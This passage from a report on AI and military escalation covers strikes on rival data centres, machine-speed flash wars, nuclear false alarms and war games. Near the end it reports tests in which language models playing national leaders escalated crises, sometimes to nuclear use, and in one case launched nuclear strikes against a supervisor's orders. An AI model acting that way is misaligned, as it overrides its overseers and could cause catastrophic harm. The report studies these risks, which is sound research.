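The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and neither country went to war over it. But Iraq and Syria had no nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China do. In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. Five months later the United States was at war with Iran. The nuclear programme was only one of the issues between them, but the war makes the comparison less reassuring.

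Game theory can explain how two governments could end up sabotaging each other even though both would prefer that neither did. Suppose each gains 3 if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do. If only one does, it gains 4 and the other gains nothing. Each government gains 1 more by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does, so both choose it and end up with 1 instead of 3. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches the same outcome in a model of the United States and China, and finds that the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the competition less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes shared dangers, such as losing control of the AI.

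### When does a strike look worthwhile?

A rough calculation in arbitrary units shows how these disagreements affect the decision. A government believes that striking a rival's training centre would avert an expected loss of 30, and that a war would cost 200. If the strike carries a 10 percent chance of war, the expected cost is 20 and striking looks worthwhile. At 20 percent, the expected cost is 40 and it does not. With $B$ for the loss averted, $W$ for the cost of war and $p$ for the chance that the strike causes one, striking looks worthwhile when

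$$p < \frac{B}{W} = \frac{30}{200} = 0.15$$

If a government estimates the chance at 10 percent when it is really 20 percent, it will go ahead expecting to gain 10, but on average it will lose 10.

The figure of 30 is itself made up of guesses. Suppose the rival's success would cost the government 100, there is a 60 percent chance that the project is as dangerous as it looks, and the strike would prevent half of the loss:

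$$B = 100 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 30$$

If poor intelligence means the chance of success is only 30 percent, the benefit falls to 15, and any risk of war above 7.5 percent is too high. The benefit also falls to 15 if the rival can rebuild quickly and the strike prevents only a quarter of the loss. Fearon's argument would lower the estimated loss of 100. But a leader who expects conquest might put the loss at 1,000, which makes the benefit 300. That leader would strike even if war were certain, unless the harm from war exceeded 300, as it surely would in a nuclear war.

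Some RAND researchers want to discourage strikes by making them less useful. Mazarr proposes that the United States disperse, conceal and harden its AI infrastructure while promising not to attack China's. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience over trying to win the race or slow it down. If a strike would prevent only a fifth of the loss because of backups, its benefit drops to 12 and a 10 percent chance of war is enough to deter the attacker.

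MAIM's supporters see the same measures as a threat. If a country moves its chips into bunkers, a rival might conclude that the country is preparing to seize control, and the rival might raise its estimate of the loss from 100 to 300. The benefit of a strike would then be 36, higher than before the bunkers. A rival might also attack before the bunkers are finished. Building resilience is therefore safer when it starts early, before either side thinks the other is close to superintelligence, and when it protects ordinary services as well as the most advanced research.

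### When the same centre also serves the army

The calculation assumes that the victim knows why the attacker struck. That is much less likely if the centre does military work too.

A hypothetical campus trains a country's next language model, forecasts the army's supplies and searches satellite images for signs of an enemy attack. If a rival bombed it to slow the research, the army's headquarters would also lose the supply forecasts and the satellite search, which is exactly what an enemy about to invade would want.

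Suppose the victim had thought there was a 5 percent chance that its rival was planning an invasion. It believes that an invader would hit this campus with a probability of 80 percent, and a rival with no such plan with a probability of 4 percent. After the strike, the chance that an invasion is coming is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.80}{0.05 \times 0.80 + 0.95 \times 0.04} \approx 0.51$$

An invader would have less reason to bomb a campus that did only research. If the chance of an invader doing so were 10 percent instead of 80 percent, the same calculation would put the chance of an invasion at about 12 percent. At 80 percent, even a careful and level-headed victim could fear an invasion. The attacker could announce that it only meant to slow the research, but an invader would have good reason to say the same.

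Retaliation here would be inadvertent escalation, because the attacker did not foresee how the victim would interpret the loss. Automated systems that prepare a response could leave the victim less time to find out what the attacker intended.

The danger of retaliation can also prevent the strike. If the campus's military role raises the chance that a strike starts a war from 10 to 20 percent, the rival's expected loss from war rises from 20 to 40, and a well-informed rival leaves the campus alone. Military dependence can therefore deter an attack, but it also makes any attack that does happen more dangerous. It deters only if the rival knows about it, and armed forces have good reasons to hide where their command software runs. A rival that mistakes the campus for a laboratory would still put the chance of war at 10 percent.

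In a crisis, the military work may instead attract an attack. Mueller notes that in a war over Taiwan, either the United States or China might attack the other's AI sector to weaken it militarily, regardless of its views on AGI. If one of them already expects to fight and values blinding the other's headquarters at 25, the benefit of the strike rises from 30 to 55. That benefit outweighs a 20 percent chance that the strike itself starts the war, a risk that would have deterred the attacker in quieter times.

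Separating military from civilian computing would reduce the risk of misunderstanding. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain that this is difficult because the two kinds of AI often work in the same way. An inspector would have to look into military and commercial secrets to tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that requires military AI to carry recognisable marks or run on distinct hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to lucrative markets.

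### When is a data centre a lawful target?

A strike has to satisfy two bodies of law. The first, the United Nations Charter, governs whether a state may use force at all. It allows force in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. Many governments also accept a right to act when an attack is imminent, but far fewer accept force against a danger that may develop later. In 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of the Iraqi reactor as a violation of the Charter.

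Training a model is not an armed attack, so a peacetime strike to stop it would very probably be illegal. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war. They concede that few people see it that way yet, but they expect attitudes to change as governments understand the danger.

Once a war has begun, the law of armed conflict governs the choice of targets. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), a data centre is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts this basic test.

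A data centre that runs targeting software for an army in combat would normally qualify as a military objective, but one that handles only hospital records and bank payments would not, even if its loss would frighten the public. A centre training a commercial model is a harder case. The protocol covers an object's intended future use, so evidence that the army will soon put the model into service would count, though the mere possibility of a purchase next year probably would not. The United States takes a broader view than most and can include economic activity that sustains a war, but many other governments and lawyers reject including such activity.

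An attacker needs evidence that a data centre serves military purposes before striking it. Iran claimed that it struck Amazon's Gulf sites because they served its enemies' armed forces. But researchers at Just Security, cited in an analysis published by Georgia Tech, did not know whether officials had given the special authorisation needed to store American military data there. The same question of military use applies to the missile strike on a state bank's data centre in Tehran on 11 March, apparently by American or Israeli forces.

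A data centre that serves both an army and civilians can still be a military objective, but an attacker must not strike it if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Suppose a campus runs an army's satellite search and also hosts the records of forty hospitals. If the army can move the search to another site within an hour, destroying the campus brings little military advantage, while the hospitals may lose access to their records for weeks. If the army has no other site and is about to launch an offensive, the advantage is much greater.

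Building such a campus in the countryside, as MAIM's supporters suggest, would protect its neighbours, but an attack could still harm a patient 500 kilometres away by leaving a doctor unable to open a file. Lawyers widely agree that an attacker must consider deaths it can foresee from such a failure. They disagree about how much weight to give lost payments or inconvenience, and about whether deleting civilian data counts as damaging a civilian object. The dispute over data matters most for cyber sabotage, which can erase records without damaging the building.

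The attacker must also take feasible precautions. If the military servers are in one hall and the hospital records are in another, it must aim at the military hall when it can. Cutting a power line may gain the same military advantage with less damage, unless the hospitals depend on that line too.

The protocol also requires defending governments to keep military objectives away from civilians and civilian objects as far as feasible. An army that moves its command software into a commercial data centre can make the building a lawful target without the hospitals and banks that rent space there ever knowing.

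## How can machine-speed command escalate a conflict?

Two governments can end up in a bigger war than either wanted if one answers an attack that never happened, or strikes early because it expects to lose its satellites by the evening. *When Speed Kills* (Michael Horowitz, 2019) examines how autonomous weapons could contribute to such escalation. It focuses on how fast they can act and on how they may leave people with less control. Neither feature is enough to widen a war unless other things also go wrong, and armies can prevent some of those.

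### Too little time to check a warning

A nuclear missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia. One fired from a submarine near the coast may take less than fifteen minutes. Suppose a radar reports a missile 20 minutes away. Officers need 4 minutes to assess the report and reach the president, and a launch order takes 6 minutes to carry out. That leaves

$$20 - 4 - 6 = 10 \text{ minutes}$$

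to work out whether the warning is true and decide what to do. If the missile is only 10 minutes away, no time is left.

The deadline matters only if the president believes that the country must launch its missiles before the enemy's missiles arrive. A country with submarines hidden at sea can wait for proof, because the submarines can still retaliate after an attack. A false warning is therefore most dangerous when nobody can get an independent report in time and leaders believe that waiting would disarm them.

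AI can rush leaders' decisions about nuclear weapons even when it is used only in conventional forces. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes governments that fear losing a conventional war so quickly that they never get to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. Such a government might adopt launch on warning, which means firing before the incoming missiles land, or pre-delegation, which gives commanders advance permission to fire. Horowitz adds that people in a hurry tend to rely on intuition rather than reasoning. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, warns that leaders may feel compelled to authorise responses before they fully understand the situation.

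Kunertova nevertheless recommends that NATO delegate some authority in advance for fast-moving situations, partly to avoid paralysis. A captain authorized to shoot down drones over the Baltic without asking first is unlikely to start a nuclear war, but would have far more power to widen the conflict if also authorized to bomb the drones' launch site inside Russia.

### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

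On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system called Oko reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Sirens sounded, a red screen flashed "launch", and the computer rated the warning at its highest confidence level. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He was right, as the system had misidentified sunlight reflecting off high clouds as missile exhaust.

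Petrov later said he had put the odds of a real attack at about even. He had a gut feeling, but he also had information that didn't come from the satellites. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and the ground radars showed nothing.

Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. That may overstate the danger, since Petrov could not launch anything himself and his superiors would have had to believe his report while their radars showed no missiles. But they might have believed it, because relations with Washington were very bad and the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people.

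As with alerts about targets, an alarm about an attack is less believable when real attacks are rarer. Suppose a warning system detects 99 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If leaders think the chance of an attack today is one in a million, an alarm should raise their estimate to about 0.1 percent. If they are in a crisis and already think the chance is one in a hundred, the same alarm should raise their estimate to 91 percent.

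The 1983 case is only a partial guide to AI. Oko did not use machine learning, so a modern detector might make fewer mistakes, or different ones. One officer's good judgment also does not show what most officers would do. In the flight-simulator experiment, most students followed a wrong instruction even though their gauges were correct.

### A thirty-day crisis in numbers

A simple model shows how much depends on people like Petrov. Two countries are in a crisis that lasts 30 days. On each day, each side has a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm, and each false alarm leads to a mistaken response unless a person stops it. If $a$ is the daily chance of a false alarm, $s$ the share of mistaken responses that people stop and $n$ the number of days, the chance that at least one goes through is

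$$P = 1 - \big(1 - a(1-s)\big)^{2n}$$

The chance is about 0.06 percent if people stop 99 percent of mistaken responses, and about 3 percent if they stop half. The table also includes a case with a better warning system that gives a tenth as many false alarms.

| Daily chance of a false alarm | People stop 99 percent | People stop half |
|---|---|---|
| **0.1 percent** | 0.06 percent | 3 percent |
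| **0.01 percent** | 0.006 percent | 0.3 percent |

The better system lowers the risk if people stay equally careful. But if users trust it too much and stop only half of its mistakes, the risk is 0.3 percent, five times as high as with the old system and sceptical users. False alarms would have to become fifty times rarer to offset that loss of scepticism.

These figures are invented, and a mistaken response could be anything from raising an alert to firing a missile, so 3 percent is not the chance of nuclear war. The formula also assumes that an alarm on Monday doesn't change the chance of one on Tuesday, that an alarm on one side doesn't affect the other, and that people are equally sceptical every time. None of these assumptions is likely to hold in a real crisis.

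Suppose the first false alarm leads both sides to raise their alert, making further false alarms ten times as likely for the rest of the crisis. If people stop half of the mistaken responses, the risk rises only from 3 percent to about 3.3 percent, because about 94 crises in 100 never have a first alarm. If the average number of alarms stays the same but they instead come in bursts of three, the risk falls to about 1.7 percent, because fewer crises have any.

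Lapses in human checking matter more. If people normally stop 99 percent of mistaken responses but only half when the crisis is at its worst, and a tenth of the false alarms occur then, the risk rises from the original 0.06 percent to about 0.35 percent, nearly six times as high. An army that measures its officers' scepticism only in calm exercises would not detect this drop in checking.

### When automated systems react to each other

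In a flash war, automated systems on both sides react to each other so fast that people struggle to stop the escalation. Paul Scharre, the former Army Ranger who described the Patriot shootdowns, warned of this in Foreign Policy (2018) and later discussed it on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

Escalation might begin when a patrol drone strays towards a border and software on the other side classifies it as an attacker and shoots it down. The first side's software detects the shot and fires at the launcher, and the second side's software fires back. The two sides are then exchanging fire, though every system has followed its rules and no commander has decided to fight.

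Whether the exchange grows depends on how strongly each side answers. If each reply uses $k$ times as many drones as the attack before it, an exchange that starts with $x_0$ drones reaches

$$x_m = x_0 k^m$$

after $m$ replies. Starting with 10 drones and a ratio of 1.2, the tenth reply involves 62 drones. With a ratio of 0.8, it involves one. At 30 seconds per reply, either exchange takes five minutes. If the sides have different ratios, what matters is their product. When one side answers with 1.5 times the force and the other with 0.6 times, each pair of replies multiplies the fighting by 0.9 and it dies down. One cautious side can therefore stop the spiral, if its commanders are willing to let the other side fire more.

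Neither side knows the other's ratio. Each can test its own software thoroughly, but both keep their rules secret, so the crisis is the first real test of the two systems together.

A flash war also requires software that is allowed to strike back, and many automated weapons don't have that permission. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018), Nathan Leys gives the Phalanx, a last-ditch defence on American warships, as an example of a weapon that has to react faster than people can. Two ships that use the Phalanx only against incoming missiles can't start a spiral of retaliation, because neither gun fires at the other ship, but software that automatically attacked the missiles' launcher could start one.

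The usual analogy for machine-speed escalation is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law puts the losses at roughly $1 trillion. Regulators found that one large automated sell order helped cause the crash. The program executing it sold faster when trading volume rose, whatever the price. High-speed traders were passing the same contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the program sold even more. A five-second pause in one futures market stopped the fall there.

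A flash war would be harder to stop than a stock market flash crash. Stock exchanges can halt trading for everyone, and in 2010 they cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. Scharre points out that battlefields have no such circuit breakers, and deaths can't be undone.

The comparison with automated trading also makes a flash war seem faster than it would be. Computers can trade the same contract a thousand times in a few seconds, but a drone has to fly to its target and a launcher eventually runs out of missiles. Cyberattacks and radio jamming are closer to trading, because they need no flight time and use up no ammunition.

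No flash war is publicly known to have happened. A brief clash may be more likely than an endless spiral. Two automated systems might fight for five minutes, run out of weapons, and leave a sunken ship and a hundred dead sailors. Even with hours to decide what to do next, people might choose to avenge those deaths.

### Striking before going blind

An army that depends on satellites and a few command centres has a reason to fight before it loses them. *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) connects this to the capability/vulnerability paradox. A new resource makes an army stronger, but the army comes to rely on it, so its opponent gains more by destroying it. Both sides then have a motive to strike first, the opponent to blind the army and the army to use its advantage while it still can.

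Suppose a government expects a loss of 100 if the enemy strikes first and blinds it. If it strikes first itself, war is certain, but it can still see and expects to lose only 40. With $p$ for the chance that the enemy will strike, attacking looks better when

$$100p > 40, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.4$$

If the army depends so heavily on its satellites that losing them would mean a loss of 200, it would attack whenever it put the chance of an enemy strike above 20 percent. If backups reduce the loss to 60, that threshold rises to about 67 percent. The enemy can make the same calculation. A government that knows its rival is close to attacking has more reason to expect an attack, which brings it closer to attacking first.

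Machine speed adds to the pressure by making the first hours seem decisive. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, a seminar summary, Horowitz warned that fighting at machine speed can let a country win or lose sooner. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), Altmann and Sauer draw on lessons from the Cold War and reach a similar conclusion, that autonomous weapons make crises less stable. Altmann and Sauer both belong to a committee that works for limits on such weapons.

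The pressure is much weaker if a single attack can't blind the army, or if neither side expects war. An army that has practised working without Maven for a day has less to fear from losing it. This preparation can calm a crisis even if nobody attacks the system, as long as the army's own leaders trust that it works.

### When a failure looks like an attack

Suppose each of two radar stations breaks down on 1 percent of days. If the failures are unrelated, both stations go down on the same day about once in 10,000 days, or once in 27 years. An officer who sees both fail then has good reason to suspect an attack. But if the stations run the same software and bad updates cause half of each station's failures, both go down about once in 200 days. An officer who doesn't know about the shared software will think a joint failure is fifty times less likely than it is.

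When a military system fails in peacetime, engineers would look for the fault and probably find it. In a crisis, the same failure looks like the start of an attack, and commanders may not want to wait for a diagnosis. The risk of escalation is greatest when the system also serves nuclear forces, because its loss would be an early sign of a first strike.

The other side can't easily clear up the misunderstanding, because a rival's denial proves little. Horowitz notes that it is hard to signal that something was an accident when software is involved.

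A third party may also trigger escalation. Johnson describes one that attacks a country's nuclear command system while posing as its rival. The victim might read this as preparation for a first strike and act against the wrong country. Scholars call this catalytic escalation. Machine speed helps the deceiver because the deception only has to last until the victim responds.

False information can have a similar effect without damaging any military system. In January 2018, residents of Hawaii received an official phone alert about an incoming ballistic missile, and a correction reached their phones 38 minutes later. Human error caused the alert, but Johnson suggests that a state such as North Korea could create similar confusion deliberately.

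He also gives a real case from February 2019, when false reports and doctored images spread through Indian social media after a terrorist attack in Kashmir. It was an election season, and calls for retaliation against Pakistan grew. The two countries soon bombed each other's territory. It is hard to say how much the false images mattered, since the attack had killed 40 Indian paramilitary police and the government had its own reasons to respond.

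### AI in nuclear warning and command

Machines have helped run nuclear forces since the 1960s. They process warnings, set missiles' targets and pass on orders. Most of their software follows fixed rules. AI that learns from examples would instead need training data, and nobody has a large collection of recorded nuclear attacks, so engineers would have to train a warning model on simulations. If a real attack or false alarm looked different from the simulations, the model could be badly wrong, and peacetime tests might not have revealed the problem.

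Designers also have to choose between a sensitive system, which gives more false alarms, and a less sensitive one, which may miss a real attack. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) sets out the optimists' view that AI could reduce both kinds of error. If it can't, the choice depends on which error a government fears more. Lora Saalman, who studies Chinese military writing, reported in 2018 that Chinese officials worried more about missing an attack than about a false alarm, the reverse of American priorities. AI might then help the United States to dismiss alarms and China to respond to them sooner, which could be dangerous in a crisis between the two.

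AI could also help leaders judge an opponent's intentions. The Soviet Union tried something similar around 1980 with VRYAN, a KGB computer program that compared Soviet and American strength and was supposed to show when the United States might be tempted to attack. Intelligence officers tended to send reports that matched their leaders' fears. The program turned these reports into numbers that seemed to confirm the fears, which led to demands for more reports of the same kind. A modern model would process far more data, but it could repeat the error if frightened people chose the data.

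The most extreme use of automation is a "dead hand", which would help a country retaliate even after an attack had killed its leaders. The Soviet Union developed one called Perimeter, though descriptions differ on how it worked and whether it ever fully entered service. In most accounts, if the system detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to officers lower down. Rockets would then fly over the country and broadcast the launch order.

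A false detection by Perimeter could have been catastrophic, but former Soviet officers said its purpose was to calm their own leaders. A leader who is sure of being able to retaliate has less reason to fire on a doubtful warning. A similar concern about assured retaliation led the American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin to suggest in 2019 that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI. *Out of the Loop Again* cites them but adds that very few scholars want to automate the use of nuclear weapons.

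A government could also put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that in theory could wait near an enemy's coast for years. A small nuclear power might feel safer with weapons that can stay hidden for so long, and so be less inclined to fire early. But there would be no crew on board to notice a fault or question a strange order. When the B-21 bomber was in development, General Robin Rand, who led the US Air Force's nuclear command, said he liked having "the man in the loop".

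Horowitz expects a country's choices about automation to depend mainly on whether it trusts its second strike, meaning its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The United States can be cautious about automation because it is confident that its submarines would survive. North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, may find automation more tempting. Dictators have a further motive to automate, because a person who secretly opposes the regime might refuse an order to launch.

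He also expects the risk to change over time. At first, people trust a new system too much. After some accidents they may trust it too little, even though it has improved, much as Union generals in the American Civil War preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better ones. Eventually, with experience, their trust matches the system's performance. The first period is the most dangerous for nuclear warning. In the second, officers might ignore a system that correctly identifies an alarm as false, though a little too much doubt may still be safer than too much trust.

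Several nuclear powers have promised to keep people in control of launch decisions, but these promises don't necessarily cover the software that determines what those people see.

### Can conventional AI threaten nuclear forces?

A country's nuclear missiles are safest when nobody can find them. Russia, China and North Korea move some of theirs on large trucks, and several countries hide missiles in submarines. If AI could combine drone video, satellite images and underwater sensor data quickly enough to track them all, an enemy might hope to destroy them with conventional weapons. The country that owned them would then have a reason to fire first.

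Destroying all of an enemy's mobile missile launchers is difficult, even when each attack is likely to succeed. An attacker with an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each of 50 launchers has only about an 8 percent chance of destroying them all. Even at 99 percent per launcher, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one survives, and one may be enough to destroy a city. The launchers also keep moving. A truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour travels 13 kilometres during a missile's 20-minute flight, so the attacker has to keep tracking it until the missile arrives.

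Submarines are even harder to find, because small underwater drones have limited batteries and can't send much data through seawater. An attacker could place sensors in narrow passages, such as the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, but Horowitz writes that it would need so many sensors that AI alone would not solve the problem.

These obstacles reassure a government only if it knows about them and believes they are real. Johnson argues that inadvertent escalation depends less on whether an attack on nuclear forces would work than on whether the other side thinks it would. He reports that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, often citing outdated or inaccurate projections. He compares this to the Cold War "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead that alarmed Americans around 1960 and turned out not to exist.

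Johnson, a British-based scholar, summarises Chinese work up to 2021 and finds both hopes and fears. Some analysts worry that American AI could overwhelm China's air defences and leave commanders less time to respond. They also fear cyberattacks on Chinese command systems, but are optimistic about using AI themselves to track an opponent's forces. The specialists in Bresnick's later review were more doubtful about China's own systems. A Chinese government could therefore plausibly overestimate American AI and consider its own unreliable, which would make it more afraid of an attack.

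An American attack could also threaten nuclear forces by accident. China mixes conventional and nuclear missiles in ways that make them hard to tell apart, and some command centres serve both. Maven might correctly recommend striking a Chinese headquarters because it controlled conventional missiles. If the headquarters also controlled nuclear missiles, Beijing could take its loss as the start of an attempt to destroy China's nuclear forces, even if the strike went exactly to plan. Speed makes this more likely if planners handle hundreds of targets a day and have no time to check what else each building is used for.

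AI adds to existing escalation risks more than it creates new ones. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Johnson argued that AI by itself is unlikely to transform the strategic balance and will mostly reinforce the destabilising effects of existing advanced weapons. A headquarters with two roles would be a dangerous target even if people had chosen it without AI.

### Why AI need not escalate a conflict

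No public case shows that AI in command escalated a conflict. Horowitz says that evidence on nuclear stability is too scarce to support even a weak empirical claim. Those who doubt the danger also have arguments that don't rest on this lack of evidence.

Kunertova concludes that governments respond to damage and deaths, whether or not AI was involved. Experts at her workshop considered how to respond to a mass attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, ranked missile strikes and cyberattacks as more escalatory, and found a nuclear response politically unacceptable. AI might even make escalation less likely if it prevented deaths. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* describes systems that can pause an attack when they detect civilians nearby, but it also warns that relying too heavily on AI could cause unintended clashes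 and leave less room for diplomacy.

This argument is strongest against the idea that AI is provocative in itself. It is weaker in the case of a false alarm or a failed radar, where a government responds to damage it expects or imagines and may learn the real extent of the damage too late.

Drones can also make an incident less serious because they carry no crew. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump approved a retaliatory strike and then called it off, saying that the expected 150 deaths would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Calling off the strike would have been much harder if Iran had killed an American pilot.

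Commanders may take more risks with drones because losing one is less likely to cause escalation than losing a pilot. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue that replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons makes war politically easier, so small conflicts become more likely, and that these can grow into larger ones. Suppose losing a pilot has a 20 percent chance of causing serious escalation and losing a drone has a 5 percent chance. Losing two pilots a year would then give a 36 percent chance of at least one escalation, while losing ten drones would give a 40 percent chance. In this example, losing five times as many drones as pilots cancels out the lower risk per loss.

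The argument that AI can provide better information is stronger. In the earlier example, an alarm during a crisis raised the estimated chance of an attack to 91 percent. Suppose AI can quickly check another source, such as images of the enemy's missile bases. Suppose also that this check would detect a real attack nine times out of ten and never give a false alarm. If the check finds nothing, the chance of an attack falls to 50 percent. If a second, equally reliable and independent check also finds nothing, it falls to about 9 percent. Petrov had to rely on his own reasoning and an empty radar screen. A modern officer could have many more reasons to doubt an alarm, provided the extra sources don't share the fault that caused it.

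Faster analysis can also give leaders more time. If AI cuts the assessment of the missile warning from 4 minutes to 1, the president has 13 minutes to decide instead of 10. Horowitz suggests this could ease the pressure and allow more careful thought. The benefit disappears if the armed forces use the extra minutes to launch sooner, or if the enemy buys faster missiles. Someone has to reserve the extra minutes in advance for the person making the decision.

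Armed forces also have strong reasons to keep control. Officers want weapons that work, they test them before use, and leaders dislike being committed to a war they haven't chosen. Horowitz therefore doubts that many armed forces would fully automate nuclear warning. He also notes that nuclear planners have always had to prepare for rapid defeat in a conventional war, so they would not be wholly unprepared for a faster one.

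These incentives are weakest in the governments that most fear losing their nuclear weapons in a first strike. They are also weaker below the nuclear level, where a commander who automates the defence of one airbase may see a clear benefit and no obvious connection to a wider war.

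## What have war games and model tests shown about escalation?

No public case shows AI in command escalating a real conflict, so researchers study invented crises. In a war game, people play governments or commanders and deal with the results of their decisions. More recently, researchers have given language models the leaders' roles. The results look contradictory. In one test, models chose the most aggressive option only once in more than 700 decisions, but in another, nearly every game passed the point at which nuclear weapons come into use.

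### Automated forces in a RAND game

RAND described an early game of this kind in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The players' forces included AI and autonomous systems, and players could choose how much freedom to give those systems. They used these settings to signal to an opponent how committed they were. The speed of the autonomous systems also led to inadvertent escalation.

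Together, those two findings mean that a commander who hands a ship's defences to software to look determined also gives up some of the time available to back down. RAND's researchers expect machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals to de-escalate, so even if the commander tried to back down in time, the other side's software might miss the signal.

The game also suggested that crewed ships and aircraft may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones. This fits Erik Lin-Greenberg's 2022 research, which found that attacks on large drones are less likely to lead to escalation than attacks on crewed aircraft. The greater risk of escalation would give an enemy more reason not to attack a crew.

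RAND called the study exploratory, and it rests on one game. Nobody knows whether the same players would have escalated with slower weapons.

### Twenty-nine officials and a rival's unknown AI

Researchers at CSIS complained that earlier games illustrated the danger without testing it. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two exercises they ran in early 2023 as a randomised experiment. The 29 players each had at least ten years of experience in national security. They advised Green State, a nuclear power whose ally, Orange State, was in a maritime dispute with a nuclear-armed rival called Purple State. One group received an estimate of how far Purple had built AI into its armed forces and government, while the other learned only that this was unknown. Their briefings were otherwise the same.

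In the first round, each player picked three of 24 responses, which ranged from diplomacy to military action. Purple then fired cruise missiles at an Orange airfield and naval base, killing about 20 Orange personnel and four Green advisers. In the third round, Purple attacked Green's satellites, early-warning radars and airfields, and hinted at nuclear weapons.

The two groups' first-round choices did not differ significantly. More than 60 percent of players in each group combined several kinds of pressure, and nobody relied on military options alone. CSIS concluded that AI is not inherently escalatory. In discussion, though, players who knew about Purple's AI worried that its automated warning systems might misread extra surveillance flights, while those who didn't know pressed harder for direct talks. CSIS also judged that not understanding a rival's algorithms makes escalation more likely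 once conventional fighting has started.

With so few players, only a very large difference between the groups would have shown up. If 7 of 14 players in one group (50 percent) and 12 of 15 in the other (80 percent) had chosen a military option, the difference would still have missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The organisers had also fixed Purple's moves in advance, so Purple escalated whatever Green did. This made the players' choices easy to compare, but it meant that no spiral of escalation could develop and restraint could not end the crisis.

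Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence*, also asked whether AI changes military decisions in a crisis. According to a Cato Institute summary of Lin-Greenberg's work, survey experiments with American national security practitioners found that the use of AI by friendly or rival forces significantly affected the practitioners' decisions. This need not contradict the CSIS result, because CSIS varied what players knew about a rival's AI, whereas the surveys concerned whether forces used AI at all. The change in the practitioners' decisions was also not necessarily towards more force.

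### How experts ranked responses to a drone attack

In the workshop exercise about a drone attack on the Baltic region, Kunertova asked the experts to rank seven possible responses by how escalatory they seemed. The options were diplomacy, electronic warfare, economic sanctions, cyberattacks, conventional strikes, directed-energy weapons (lasers and microwaves), and a nuclear explosion designed to disable the drones' electronics. The experts preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, and they rejected the nuclear explosion. They placed directed-energy weapons alongside conventional strikes and regarded sanctions as a medium-term tool.

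Participants also thought nearby enemy troops were more escalatory than an AI-powered swarm, which fits Kunertova's view that AI is not provocative in itself. But every drone in the scenario used AI. Testing whether that mattered would have required a second group to consider the same damage from human-steered drones. The experts were also only discussing their choices, with no enemy responding and no casualties to explain to a parliament.

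### The first tests of language models

NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game at George Mason University in which people played against ChatGPT, which took the role of Russia. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform had anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard under naval escort, and NATO had to decide whether this was commerce or a military move. ChatGPT's instructions required it to weigh strategic priorities, institutional pressures and the risk of escalation before each move.

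Most tests leave people out. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had a single model play eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models they tested this way escalated, sometimes suddenly, and a few runs ended with the use of nuclear weapons. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, notes that the most escalatory and unpredictable model was the only one not trained on human feedback. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) report in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and that a 2025 test of 12 newer models had similar results, including nuclear strikes launched against a supervisor's orders.

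Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a war game about a crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when the scenario changed, as Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*.

### Payne's nuclear crisis game

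In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) let a crisis develop over many turns. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional powers modelled loosely on the Cold War rivals. State Alpha had better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads, while State Beta had a much larger army and 347 warheads. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

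On each turn, a model assessed the situation and its rival's credibility, forecast the rival's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 actions described in words: eight concessions, one return to the starting position, 11 kinds of non-nuclear pressure or attack, and ten nuclear steps. Payne gave each action a hidden number, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

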